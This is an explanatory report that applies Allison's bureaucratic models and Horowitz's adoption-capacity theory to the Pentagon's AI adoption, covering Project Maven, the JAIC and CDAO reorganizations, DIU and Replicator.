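# Bureaucratic explanations of the Pentagon's adoption of military AI

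## What do the competing explanations of military adoption claim?

Bureaucratic explanations of military policy treat a defense ministry as a collection of organizations and officials. They trace decisions to routines, budgets and bargaining inside the government, while other explanations look first to the country's strategic interests. The approach developed in the 1960s and 1970s in studies of American foreign policy, and writers have since applied it to the US Defense Department's trouble putting artificial intelligence to ordinary use. In 2018 an advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, wrote that the department "does not have an innovation problem; it has an innovation adoption problem." Andrew Imbrie, a former State Department official, took up that point in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (2019). He wrote that more money and better software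 might help, but that adoption depends more fundamentally on bureaucratic politics.

Four groups matter most here. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, a mix of political appointees and career staff, writes policy, reviews budgets and houses the department's central AI office. The services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) train and equip the forces, and they hold most of the money for buying weapons. The combatant commands run operations in regions such as the Indo-Pacific with what the services supply. Congress funds programs individually, so its members can keep funding a program the Secretary wants to end or refuse to fund one the Secretary wants to start. Disputes over roles date back to the department's beginnings. In March 1948 the first secretary of defense, James Forrestal, met the service chiefs at Key West to divide up their roles. They reached an agreement,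 but the services kept fighting over nuclear weapons and missiles.

### Allison's three models

The best-known bureaucratic explanations come from the political scientist Graham Allison. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), he explained the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962 three times, each time using a different model of what a government is. He expanded the argument in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971) and revised it with Philip Zelikow in 1999.

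Allison uses the example of a chess game shown on a screen, with the players out of sight. Most viewers would assume that one person is moving the pieces according to a plan. But the moves might also come from several semi-independent organizations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or from a group of players with different aims who bargain over every move.

The unitary actor model (Allison's Model I) treats a nation's action as the choice of a single decision-maker. In this model, the government has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what each option would bring, and it picks the option that ranks highest. An analyst using the model starts from what a country did and infers an aim that this action would have served better than the alternatives. The relevant evidence is the strategic situation, the stated goals and the disadvantages of the alternatives.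 If an option's disadvantages grow, the government should become less likely to choose it. As Allison recognized, the model's weakness is that an imaginative analyst can always find some rationale for what a government did.

The organizational process model (Model II) seeks to explain an organization's output. Governments divide problems among large organizations, which handle them through standard operating procedures, the fixed routines for recurring tasks such as budgeting, testing or buying. Leaders can disturb these organizations but cannot control them in detail. So the best forecast of an organization's behavior or budget next year is this year's with a small adjustment. Projects that require existing units to do unfamiliar work rarely turn out as designed. Analysts using this model look for evidence in manuals, budget histories and plans that predate the decision.

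The missile crisis is a good example. At first, most of Kennedy's advisers wanted a limited air strike on the Soviet missiles. Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and because American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", they concluded that only extensive bombing would work. In the second week, a closer look showed that the Soviets would need six days to move and reassemble a missile, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade. Allison did allow that organizations could change suddenly if leaders committed to change had a budget surplus, or after several years of tight budgets or a dramatic failure.

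The bureaucratic politics model (Model III) treats policy as the outcome of bargaining among officials with different interests and unequal power, which comes from formal authority, expertise, allies and skill in using them. Established procedures, which Allison called action channels, determine who takes part. For weapons, the channel is the annual budget process. The model's famous proposition is "where you stand depends on where you sit," which Allison thought most reliable for budgets and procurement. In the postwar dispute over the B-36 bomber, nobody was surprised that an admiral called the plane a bad gamble while the Air Force secretary praised its reach. Bargaining often produces a result that no participant intended. To show that bargaining shaped a policy, an analyst needs to know who wanted what and who conceded, which requires interviews, memoirs and testimony.

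Allison deliberately chose a hard case for bureaucratic explanations. The unitary actor model ought to do well when a small group is making decisions in a crisis under threat of nuclear war, so any trace of routine or bargaining there is suggestive. He also said his three accounts were meant more to generate hypotheses than to test them, which later users have sometimes forgotten.

### The critics

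Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, made the most thorough attack on the logic of Allison's models. They sorted models of policymaking by four assumptions: whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether several decision-makers share goals, whether decision-makers are fully rational, and whether they have complete information. Allison's organizational process and bureaucratic politics models can both fall into the same category, with several imperfectly rational actors who want different things. If so, it is hard to say which of the two a piece of evidence supports. Bendor and Hammond also thought Allison's unitary actor model was too simple to be a fair rival to the other two, because its decision-maker faced no uncertainty and no opponent whose moves it had to anticipate.

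Their objection to the organizational process model matters more for technology. Allison inferred that simple routines produce simple, predictable behavior, which does not follow. If the Defense Department had a rule of spending a tenth of its budget on research, that simple rule would produce new weapons year after year, each with its own new procedures. Organizations can also be more reliable than their parts. When the Navy developed the Polaris missile, it set several teams to work independently on one key component. If each of *n* teams has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With four teams that each have a 30 percent chance, it is about 76 percent. Routine therefore need not mean stagnation, and an analyst who blames routine for delay has to specify which routine.

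The main criticism of the bureaucratic politics model is that it ignores hierarchy, since a president has little reason to bargain with people he can fire. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Stephen Krasner argued that presidents pick the heads of the big bureaucracies, set the rules they operate under, and can force them to produce alternatives on any issue the president cares about. Bendor and Hammond largely agreed, but they noted that a superior's position weakens when a subordinate has backers elsewhere, above all in Congress, or knows things the superior does not. They added that an information advantage would more likely lead to quiet manipulation than to open bargaining. They also cited a 1975 study by Kohl, who found that bureaucratic politics flourished mostly where the president and his aides paid little attention or had no clear preference.

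That partly answers Krasner and helps explain the Pentagon's decisions. Presidents rarely pay attention to data standards or to which office tests a drone, and the services have many allies in Congress. Bargaining will therefore probably matter more in such matters than it did in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The same question applies to the Secretary of Defense, one level below the president.

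Edward Rhodes tested the "where you sit" proposition quantitatively in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (1994). The US Navy has rival communities of aviators, surface officers and submariners, and its top officer comes from one of them. If the proposition is right, spending should shift toward aviation under an aviator and toward submarines under a submariner. Rhodes found little sign of this, and thought that ideas about naval warfare explained the Navy's choices better. Defenders of the proposition can reply that the top officer has to hold the whole service together and is only one of many people who influence the budget. The finding is weaker evidence against the organizational process model, because budget routines should produce stable shares.

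In the 1999 edition, Allison and Zelikow renamed the organizational process model "organizational behavior". The historian Barton Bernstein judged in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the revision left some of the conceptual problems unresolved.

Imbrie's response in War on the Rocks was to stop asking whether bureaucratic politics matters and to ask when. Political scientists call the underlying fault "under-specification", meaning that the theory does not spell out the conditions under which it holds. He proposed four:

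- It matters less in a crisis, when presidential authority is at its height, and more in quiet periods.
- It matters more while officials are formulating and carrying out a policy than while leaders are setting the agenda or choosing among options.
- It matters more when career employees make the decisions than when political appointees do.
- It matters less for the use of force and more for dividing scarce resources.

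In 2019 Imbrie thought most of these conditions pointed toward a large role for bureaucracies in AI. There was no immediate crisis, leaders had already declared AI a priority, and few of them understood it well enough to do without their experts. But the conditions can conflict. A political appointee dividing up a drone budget, for example, meets the condition about resources but not the one about career staff, and Imbrie did not say how much weight each condition should get.

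### Adoption-capacity theory

A separate line of research concerns why some military innovations spread quickly around the world while others hardly spread at all. In a 2010 book, summarized in Albert Chavez's Strategic Studies Quarterly review *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of an innovation depends on two factors. The first is financial intensity, roughly the cost of acquiring the innovation, which depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology has a commercial market. The second is organizational capital, a military's ability to reorganize itself to use the innovation. A state adopts an innovation when it can both afford it and reorganize to use it. Otherwise, it may look for an ally that has the innovation or for a cheaper way to counter it.

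It would be circular to call a military adaptable only after watching it adapt, so Horowitz uses three indicators that an analyst can check beforehand. The first is critical task focus, or how narrowly the organization defines its purpose. A navy that exists to win battleship duels has less room for new ideas than one that exists to control the sea. The second, experimentation, is measured by spending on research and development and should make change easier. The third, organizational age, should make change harder because older organizations tend to accumulate layers of decision-making and people who can say no.

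The book's cases differ in how much money and reorganization they required. Nuclear weapons were enormously expensive but required comparatively little reorganization, so the main barrier was financial, and that barrier has fallen over time. Suicide bombing is cheap but organizationally demanding. Older, previously successful groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. The dreadnought battleship cost a great deal, but it also made existing fleets obsolete, which gave Germany an opening against Britain because Germany had a smaller old fleet to abandon.

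Carrier warfare was hard on both counts, and it is the case closest to the Pentagon's situation. Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but, because it was the best in the world at using battleships, saw carrier planes mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and realized that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier operations and failed.

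Horowitz acknowledged that the theory needs some adjustment to apply to AI. It concerns major military innovations, meaning large changes in how a force fights, and in 2018 he thought no use of AI yet qualified. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which are enabling technologies with many uses. If the useful military versions stay close to commercial products, they will spread fast and no country will keep a lead for long. If they depend on specialized defense research, the first countries to use them will gain more. In either case, a rich military can fail to adapt its organization, and Horowitz warned that the United States could end up like the Royal Navy with its carriers. In a talk two years later, according to a summary by the research firm NSI (2020), he said the main obstacles to adopting military innovations are often organizational, not financial or technological.

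To explain adoption within a single military, Horowitz borrows the distinction between sustaining and disruptive technologies from business research. A sustaining technology helps an organization do what it already does. His example is software that sorts drone video, the aim of the Pentagon's Project Maven, because it threatens no high-status job. A disruptive technology changes which jobs carry prestige or what the force consists of. Replacing a few expensive piloted aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would be disruptive, and automated battle management might be too. The Air Force, with fighter pilots at the top, had already hesitated to invest in uninhabited aircraft.

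The measures describe whole militaries and change slowly, so they cannot easily explain why the same department moved faster in one year than in another. They also give a mixed result for the United States, which spends heavily on research but has an old and very successful military.

Horowitz later took the idea into government. By January 2024 he was a deputy assistant secretary of defense, and he had helped reissue the department's autonomous weapons directive in 2023. He told an audience that the department had launched initiatives "designed to improve our [AI] adoption capacity" and that they were starting to pay off, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI adoption efforts are starting to pay off, Pentagon official says*. The uses he described were mostly back-office ones, such as gathering information for Army promotion boards, which are clear examples of sustaining technology. His remarks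 are an official's testimony about his own department's work, so they are weaker evidence for the theory than an outsider's test would be.

### One drone, four readings

The X-47B was an experimental jet drone that could autonomously take off from and land on an aircraft carrier. The Navy flew it from carriers in 2013 but never made it a program of record, an acquisition program with its own continuing line in the defense budget. The Navy later bought a different carrier drone, the MQ-25, mainly to refuel piloted fighters.

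Horowitz gives the X-47B as an example of bureaucratic resistance to a disruptive technology, and Imbrie repeats the example. Horowitz writes of the US military's failure to fund the drone, while Imbrie writes of a decision by the Navy. For the bureaucratic politics model, it matters whether admirals, the Secretary's office or Congress stopped the program. Both writers use the case as an illustration, which does not rule out other explanations. The readings below are inferences from the theories.

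On the unitary actor model, the government compared the X-47B drone with the alternatives and decided they were better. The X-47B was a demonstrator, and a combat version would have cost much more. Documents from the time showing that piloted aircraft did the job better for the price would support this explanation, as would renewed interest in a combat drone once the threat or the price changed.

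An organizational process analyst would begin with the budget. Piloted aircraft have an established budget line and an office that routinely requests more of them each year, while an experiment has neither. The refueling drone fits this explanation well because it does a job the carrier air wing already had. Strong evidence for the explanation would be requirements that officials copied from older aircraft and funding shares that barely changed under different leaders.

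Under the bureaucratic politics model, the tanker might be a settlement between people who wanted a strike drone and people who wanted none. Establishing that would require identifying those people and showing that their positions matched their jobs and that somebody traded something. A compromise that no one had originally proposed would be strong evidence. If every faction had asked for a tanker from the start, the model would be hard to defend.

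Adoption-capacity theory attributes the Navy's choice of a tanker drone over a strike drone mainly to the interests of its pilots. The Navy could afford the drone, but a strike version threatened pilots' careers and a tanker did not. Naval aviators were themselves the upstarts when the Navy adopted aircraft carriers, but they are now the establishment. The most useful evidence would come from comparing navies. The theory would have much stronger support if navies without a powerful corps of carrier pilots took up strike drones sooner, at similar cost and facing similar threats.

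All four explanations can account for the Navy's choice of a tanker over a strike drone, so that choice alone can't show which is right. The most useful single document would be an internal Navy assessment that rated the strike drone as the better buy before the Navy turned it down. It would be strong evidence against the unitary actor model, but it wouldn't help distinguish among the other three.

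### What to look for in the later cases

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the theories work at different levels. Allison wrote that the three models are not exclusive alternatives, and his discussion of surrender in war shows how they can fit together. Strategic costs set a broad range within which a losing country might give up, and its organizations and politics determine when it does. Adoption could work the same way. Threats and technology make some uses of AI worth having, and adoption-capacity theory predicts which of those a given military will find hard to absorb. Routines and bargaining then shape what it buys and when. Horowitz's "organizational capital" is in part a summary measure of the resistance whose internal workings Allison's models describe.

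In *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, Drezner (2000) argued that agencies founded to promote an idea face a trade-off between surviving and thriving, and that insulation from other bureaucracies improves their odds of survival. An AI office that answers only to the Secretary might therefore survive but change little in the military services.

The theories differ on the speed, timing and content of adoption, and on the effect of new leaders. The table's entries on budgets and routines follow Allison's propositions, those on sustaining and disruptive uses follow Horowitz, and the rest are inferences.

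| | Unitary actor | Organizational process | Bureaucratic politics | Adoption-capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Rises with the threat and the expected payoff | Slow; last year's budget plus a little | Uneven; quick where one coalition controls the channel, slow where many can block | Quick for sustaining uses, slow for disruptive ones, even with ample money |
| Timing | Soon after the threat or the technology changes | Follows the budget cycle; sharp moves after a surplus, long cuts or a visible failure | Follows changes in posts, alliances and deadlines | No precise dates; later in older militaries with a narrow idea of their task |
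| Content | Whatever best serves the stated goal | New tools for old jobs | Compromises that nobody first proposed | Tools that leave high-status jobs alone |
| New leaders | Little effect unless their goals differ | New titles and orders, much the same procedures and budget shares | Real change if they have allies, and reversal when they leave | Little effect unless they change promotions or the service's idea of its main task |

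## Why has the Pentagon kept reorganizing its AI offices?

Since 2017 the Defense Department has created a central AI office, raised its rank, merged it with others, moved it down a level and renamed it. One likely reason is that reorganizing is easy. A deputy secretary can move an office with a two-page memo, while moving the services' money toward AI takes the annual budget process and sometimes a new law. This is an inference from what the memos and statutes did and did not change, and the officials involved gave other reasons.

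The last two columns of the table go by formal authority only, because the memos don't record what each official had asked for.

| Step | Who ordered it | Whom the AI office answered to | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, April 2017 | Deputy Secretary Work | Deputy secretary | Intelligence under secretary | Separate AI projects in defense intelligence |
| JAIC, June 2018 | Deputy Secretary Shanahan | Chief information officer | Chief information officer | Research and engineering under secretary |
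| JAIC's new reporting line, January 2021 | Congress | Deputy secretary | JAIC | Chief information officer |
| CDAO, February 2022 | Deputy Secretary Hicks | Deputy secretary | CDAO | Defense Digital Service, chief information officer |
| Move of the CDAO, August 2025 | Deputy Secretary Feinberg | Research and engineering under secretary | Research and engineering under secretary | CDAO |
| AI strategy and reorganization, January 2026 | Secretary Hegseth | Research and engineering under secretary | Research and engineering under secretary | Other innovation offices, and offices whose rules a new board could waive |
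| Super Intelligence Office, late 2026 | President Trump | No reported change | Nobody | Nobody |

### Project Maven and the buying routines

Deputy Secretary Robert Work created Project Maven through a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first job was to pick out objects in drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. According to a Department of Defense news story, the initial list had 38 classes of object. The under secretary for intelligence oversaw the team and the military services had seats on its steering group, but the team reported directly to Work and updated him monthly. Work also told the team to add its software to existing programs of record in 90-day sprints, so it did not need approval for a whole new system.

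Winning that approval can take years. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy at the JAIC, described the obstacles in *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, a 2023 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Joint Staff's requirements process fixes what a system must do before a company starts work. One organization then develops the system, another buys it and a third uses it. Each stage has its own category of money, which generally cannot legally be spent on another. Software also needs an "authority to operate", a security approval for the network it will run on, which routinely takes 6 to 18 months. An unplanned update can send the program back to the start. This sequence works reasonably well for a submarine, but a machine-learning model needs new data and retraining throughout its life, so the people developing, buying and using it have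 to work at the same time.

Maven's team of six ran the stages in parallel. According to Allen (2017), none of them was an AI expert, so they first found people who were, with help from the office that became DIU. While workers labeled more than 150,000 images by hand, others built computing clusters and trained early algorithms, and analysts tried rough versions and reported problems. The first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017, just over six months after the project started, and Allen put the cost at about $70 million. According to CSIS, Colin Carroll, who worked on Maven from the beginning, later put its research budget at $257 million a year and said it had 400 data labelers.

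The Project Maven team still used ordinary contracts. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined four contracts and a cooperative agreement that Maven had awarded through an Army contracting office. It found that the work followed federal buying rules and that Maven's chief watched the contractors closely, with long meetings every week. But the team was improvising its measures and procedures without writing them down, so the knowledge could be lost when people left. After the inspectors discussed this with the team in October 2021, Maven produced a standard operating procedure and an acquisition guide. The evaluation concerned contract supervision, so it is not evidence that the algorithms were accurate.

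Maven's creation fits a top-down explanation well, since Work saw a need, picked a tool and protected the team himself. The organizational process model explains why he needed a special team. It also fits the later change from an improvised way of working to a written routine. Allen's interviews suggest why older routines persist even when leaders want speed. One interviewee told him that wrongly approving software could more easily damage an authorizing official's career than wrongly refusing it.

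Some of the people who blame bureaucracy have something to sell. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying that the West had lost deterrence against China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, so it gains when the department buys faster. Applied Intuition, which sells autonomy software, helped pay for Allen's CSIS paper. The inspectors had no such stake, and they also concluded that the department's existing procedures did not cover this kind of work.

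### The JAIC had duties but little money

In June 2018 Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan tried to spread AI across the whole department by creating the JAIC under the chief information officer, Dana Deasy. Mike Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, was a far more prominent advocate of AI but received no clear role in the center, as Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) pointed out. The services had to "coordinate" with Deasy on AI projects worth more than $15 million a year and kept full authority over smaller ones. Google's first Maven contract, worth $9 million, would have fallen below that threshold. Futurism reported an estimated cost of $1.7 billion over several years for the center, but Work, who had left office by then, called its initial funding "quite modest".

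Congress soon required a report on the department's AI efforts, and the JAIC's director, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, hired the RAND Corporation to write it. RAND's researchers conducted 102 interviews in 2019, mostly with defense officials. They concluded that the department had failed to give the JAIC "visibility, authorities, and resource commitments", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019). The JAIC could advise the military services but not direct them, and many interviewees were unsure what it was for.

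RAND's stronger remedy was to give the JAIC legal authority over budgets and personnel in the services. Congress would have had to reverse its recent moves to give the service chiefs more control over buying. The weaker remedy was a council that the JAIC director would chair but not control. RAND's recommendation to strengthen the JAIC was not very surprising, since the JAIC had commissioned the study.

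Congress did neither. *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), part of the annual defense policy law, made the JAIC's director report to the deputy secretary "without intervening authority" for two years, with an option to continue. *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VII, Section 808* let the center make its own purchases, but capped new contracts at $75 million a year, about a hundredth of one percent of the defense budget, and set the authority to expire in October 2025. Congress also asked for regular reports on whether a posting to the JAIC hurt service members' careers, which suggests that some legislators doubted the services would reward such a posting. C4ISRNET (2020) reported that the center was by then turning from its own projects to solving the services' problems.

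The bureaucratic politics model explains this episode best. A single decision-maker who wanted AI everywhere would have had little reason to give the JAIC responsibility without the means to carry it out. The result looks like a settlement in which the JAIC got a better place on the organization chart and the services kept their budgets, though the record doesn't show who traded what. There was also a reasonable case for leaving control with the services, because they know their own operations. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, welcomed the 2018 arrangement partly because it was not too centralized.

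### The CDAO merger

In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered a merger that created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). It replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) and took in the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer's staff and Advana, a data-analysis platform from the comptroller's office. A senior official told Federal News Network (2021) that the older offices had been operating "as if the others don't exist", and that the department did not think of the new one as a management layer. But it did add a layer above the Digital Service, whose leaders had reported directly to the secretary's office and tended to believe that this let them work quickly.

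Hicks signed two further memos on February 1, 2022, the day the office opened. The Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) gave the CDAO the JAIC's buying authority, access to all the department's data and the right to ask other offices to waive their rules. The Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) divided duties between the CDAO and each of six senior officials. The chief information officer kept networks, cloud computing and cybersecurity. The under secretary for research and engineering led AI policy from basic research through developmental prototypes, and the CDAO led adoption from operational prototypes onward. The chief data officer in effect had two bosses, because an earlier law required that post to report through the chief information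 officer.

The role-clarity memo is fairly good evidence of bargaining. A deputy secretary who could impose a design would have less need to tell six officials which roles they were keeping, although a careful manager might do the same to prevent confusion. The line between research and adoption also looks like an old routine, because it splits AI development into stages much as the department does with hardware. Allen's account of Maven suggests that handoffs between such stages slow software down.

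Hicks wanted a draft of a permanent charter by June 2022. The Department of Defense issued the charter, *DoDD 5105.89* (2024), in November 2024, nearly two and a half years after that deadline. That is a long time to define one office, but the delay could have come from disagreement or just slow staff work.

### The dispute over the 2025 move

Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg undid part of Hicks's design on August 14, 2025. He gave Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, "authority, direction, and control" over the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. In 2018, the under secretary's post had no clear role in the JAIC, the CDAO's predecessor. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) notes that Feinberg presented the move as a way to carry out the White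 House's AI Action Plan. He also ordered three reviews of the department's AI work, due within 60 to 120 days. A defense official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the change would "not create additional review layers or bureaucratic processes."

A week later, two former officials predicted the opposite. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) called the move a demotion. They argued that it would signal to the military that AI was still a research project, and that the CDAO's work would now have to pass through the slow administrative and budget process that had held AI back before. Their main evidence for the old arrangement was a command-and-control program under the CDAO. The program had been widely criticized, but it produced a basic working version within 18 months and reached users around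 the world six months later. Radha Iyengar Plumb had run the CDAO, so she was partly defending her own record.

In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and put six innovation offices, including DIU, under Michael. Mike Brown, a former director of DIU, viewed this change more favorably. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* that the offices had multiplied until "it became confusing".

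The prediction that the department would treat AI as a research project has not held up well. Vincent (2025) reported that by December 2025 Michael was planning to supply commercial AI directly to users. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy required the department to adopt the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release. In May the department raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. But it missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry 2026).

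The promise about review layers is harder to judge. The CDAO's chief gained one more superior, but that need not mean an extra review. Settling the question would require comparing approval times before and after August 2025. Under the bureaucratic politics model, the demotion could also have helped, because an ambitious under secretary with White House backing might do more for an office than a busy deputy secretary to whom it reports directly.

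Work, Shanahan, Hicks and Feinberg each drew up a new arrangement, although the stated goal of getting AI into use faster hardly changed between 2017 and 2025. That counts against the unitary actor model, which predicts that new leaders will make little difference unless their goals differ. But it doesn't prove that bargaining produced the changes, because each deputy may have believed that the last design was poor.

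### What the Barrier Removal Board could not remove

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also created the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not imposed by law. In 2022 the CDAO could only ask the owner of a rule for a waiver, but the board can grant one itself, so the owners appear to have lost a veto. The board cannot waive the legal restrictions on categories of money.

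Kane and Chaudhry credit the department with clearing barriers that were "long overdue for removal", though they don't list individual waivers. Their central argument is that waiving a rule doesn't supply the engineers or the test ranges. Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, but he and Kane object to poor testing partly because it will slow adoption, since commanders avoid tools they don't trust.

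They describe five shortages: skilled people, computing power, usable data, evaluation and timely authority to operate. The shortage of evaluation seems the most serious. Hegseth cut the staff of the department's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The CDAO's Responsible AI Office took on much of the work of checking AI systems, then lost staff to a buyout program and a return-to-office order. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 called for reliable AI without naming an office to assure it. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight subcommittee, and by August the department had missed the deadlines for all three.

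As a result, outsiders know little about how well Maven performs. In 2024 tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those were still the latest public figures in August 2026, and the department had no independent way to measure whether the gap had closed. Security approvals also remained slow. None of the department's decision-makers surveyed in mid-2026 reported getting one in under six months.

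Adoption-capacity theory fits most of this, since the department had the money but lacked the people and procedures. The organizational process model also fits, because in it leaders can suspend a routine by order but need much longer to build one. The cut to the testing office is different because Hegseth chose it, and nothing in Kane and Chaudhry's account suggests that old habits or rival offices pushed him into it.

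### Why Maven spread anyway

Maven kept growing while the offices around it changed. Toh and Ayoub write that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, took over Maven's geospatial work in 2023. The Maven Smart System added phone locations, social media and radar to the original video, and more combatant commands began using it. The Pentagon planned to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the system through 2029, almost three times what it had first budgeted in 2024.

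On March 9, 2026, Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record and move it from the geospatial agency to the CDAO within 30 days, according to Forecast International's *AI in Iran*. Toh and Ayoub describe Project Maven as already a program of record, so the order may have extended that status to the Palantir system.

Maven spread early on largely because it fit work that intelligence staff already did. Analysts were counting cars and people on screens and typing the totals into spreadsheets, and they had far more video than they could watch. Allen expected them to move on to more valuable analysis, so they had little reason to resist. Later uses also fit existing work. Targeting staffs already built databases of possible targets, matched weapons to them and estimated the damage, and Forecast International describes Maven as compressing some of those steps. Office design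 mattered at the start, when Work's protection let a small team move fast. It probably mattered less afterward, because the system kept growing under different owners.

Wartime demand also seems to have mattered more than office design. Maven's first users were fighting the Islamic State, so its developers got constant feedback from real missions. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, nine days before Feinberg's letter. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model running inside it, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

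The war may well have sped up the order, but it cannot explain the earlier growth, such as the Army contract worth up to $99.8 million that Palantir announced in September 2024 to widen access to the system. Staff had also probably started preparing the order before the war, because nine days is so short a time. Once Maven is fully established as a program of record, it will have the continuing budget line that the X-47B drone never got, and the budget routines that obstruct new projects will tend to protect it.

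The latest change to the central office was a top-down choice by the president that applied to the whole government. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who oversees the office, said its programs would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner" (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The redesigned website lists only two of the office's leaders. In late November Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running the Maven Smart System, and an anonymous source told Vincent that Army Col. Molly Solsbury no longer held the job.

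## What happened when DIU and Replicator tried to field technology faster?

Project Maven added software to systems the services already had. Buying a new drone in large numbers is harder, because one of the services has to ask for it, pay for it year after year and train people to use it. The Defense Department has made two main attempts to speed this up centrally. In 2015 it set up the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which pays commercial companies to build prototypes, and in 2023 it began Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. DIU could sign contracts quickly but depended on the services to buy in quantity. Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones to troops by its deadline, partly because the services controlled money and contracts.

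### DIU's prototype contracts

Ash Carter, then secretary of defense, opened DIU in Silicon Valley in August 2015. Commercial companies were ahead of the defense industry in software, small drones and machine learning, but many avoided the Pentagon because its contracts took years and came with special accounting rules. Carter wanted a nearby office that could deal with these companies on something like commercial terms.

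In an ordinary purchase, officials write a detailed specification and companies bid to meet it under a long set of federal rules. DIU mostly uses "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most of those rules. Its staff post a short description of a military problem, companies reply with a brief pitch, and the two sides negotiate the price and the rights to the design. DIU aims to finish this within a few months. If a company won its agreement in a competition and its prototype works, the department can order production from that company without a second competition, though someone still has to fund the order.

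DIU's reporting line has changed several times. When Carter relaunched the office in 2016, he had its head report directly to him. In 2018 it moved under the under secretary for research and engineering. Secretary Lloyd Austin restored the direct line in April 2023, when he appointed Doug Beck as director, according to *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history of Replicator by former deputy secretary Hicks and her speechwriter, Sherman. The direct line seems to have survived the January 2026 reorganization that put DIU under Emil Michael. An official said in October that DIU's acting director reported directly to Hegseth (Vincent 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*).

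### Why a working prototype can go unbought

Defense officials call the gap between a prototype and a regular purchase the "valley of death". In 2021, Hicks had the research and engineering office map the whole process, and she and Sherman write that the map showed several such gaps. Projects died between basic research and advanced development, between a prototype and a program of record, and between a program of record and production on a useful scale.

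The second gap matters most for DIU. Suppose one of its drones passed its trials in January 2024. DIU had no budget for buying thousands, so a service had to adopt the drone. The service's staff would write a requirement that the drone could meet, and a program office would take charge of the drone. The service would then have to fund it, usually by spending less on something else. By January 2024 the services had already settled their budget requests for fiscal year 2025, which began that October. The first realistic chance was therefore fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. That would leave 21 months without production money, and a small company could run out of cash in that time.

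Congress can make the wait longer by failing to pass a budget on time. It then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely freezes spending at the previous year's amounts, line by line, and a new drone has no line from the previous year. Hicks and Sherman count nearly five years under such laws between 2011 and the start of Replicator. In November 2023, Hicks told the Defense Writers Group (2023) that she was on her ninth continuing resolution as deputy secretary.

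The organizational process model explains this well because none of it requires anyone to oppose the drone. But a service that dislikes a drone can use the same steps to kill it by leaving it out of the next budget, and from outside the two cases look alike. Some prototypes also should fail. Hicks and Sherman say the valleys are useful when they weed out weaker ideas, and in a separate program of joint experiments, nine of the first 23 projects proved mature enough to pass to the services.

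### How Replicator found its money and its drones

Hicks announced Replicator on August 28, 2023. She promised to field "multiple thousands" of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. The drones were supposed to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles, and Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do. Replicator was also meant to teach the department to buy such systems faster.

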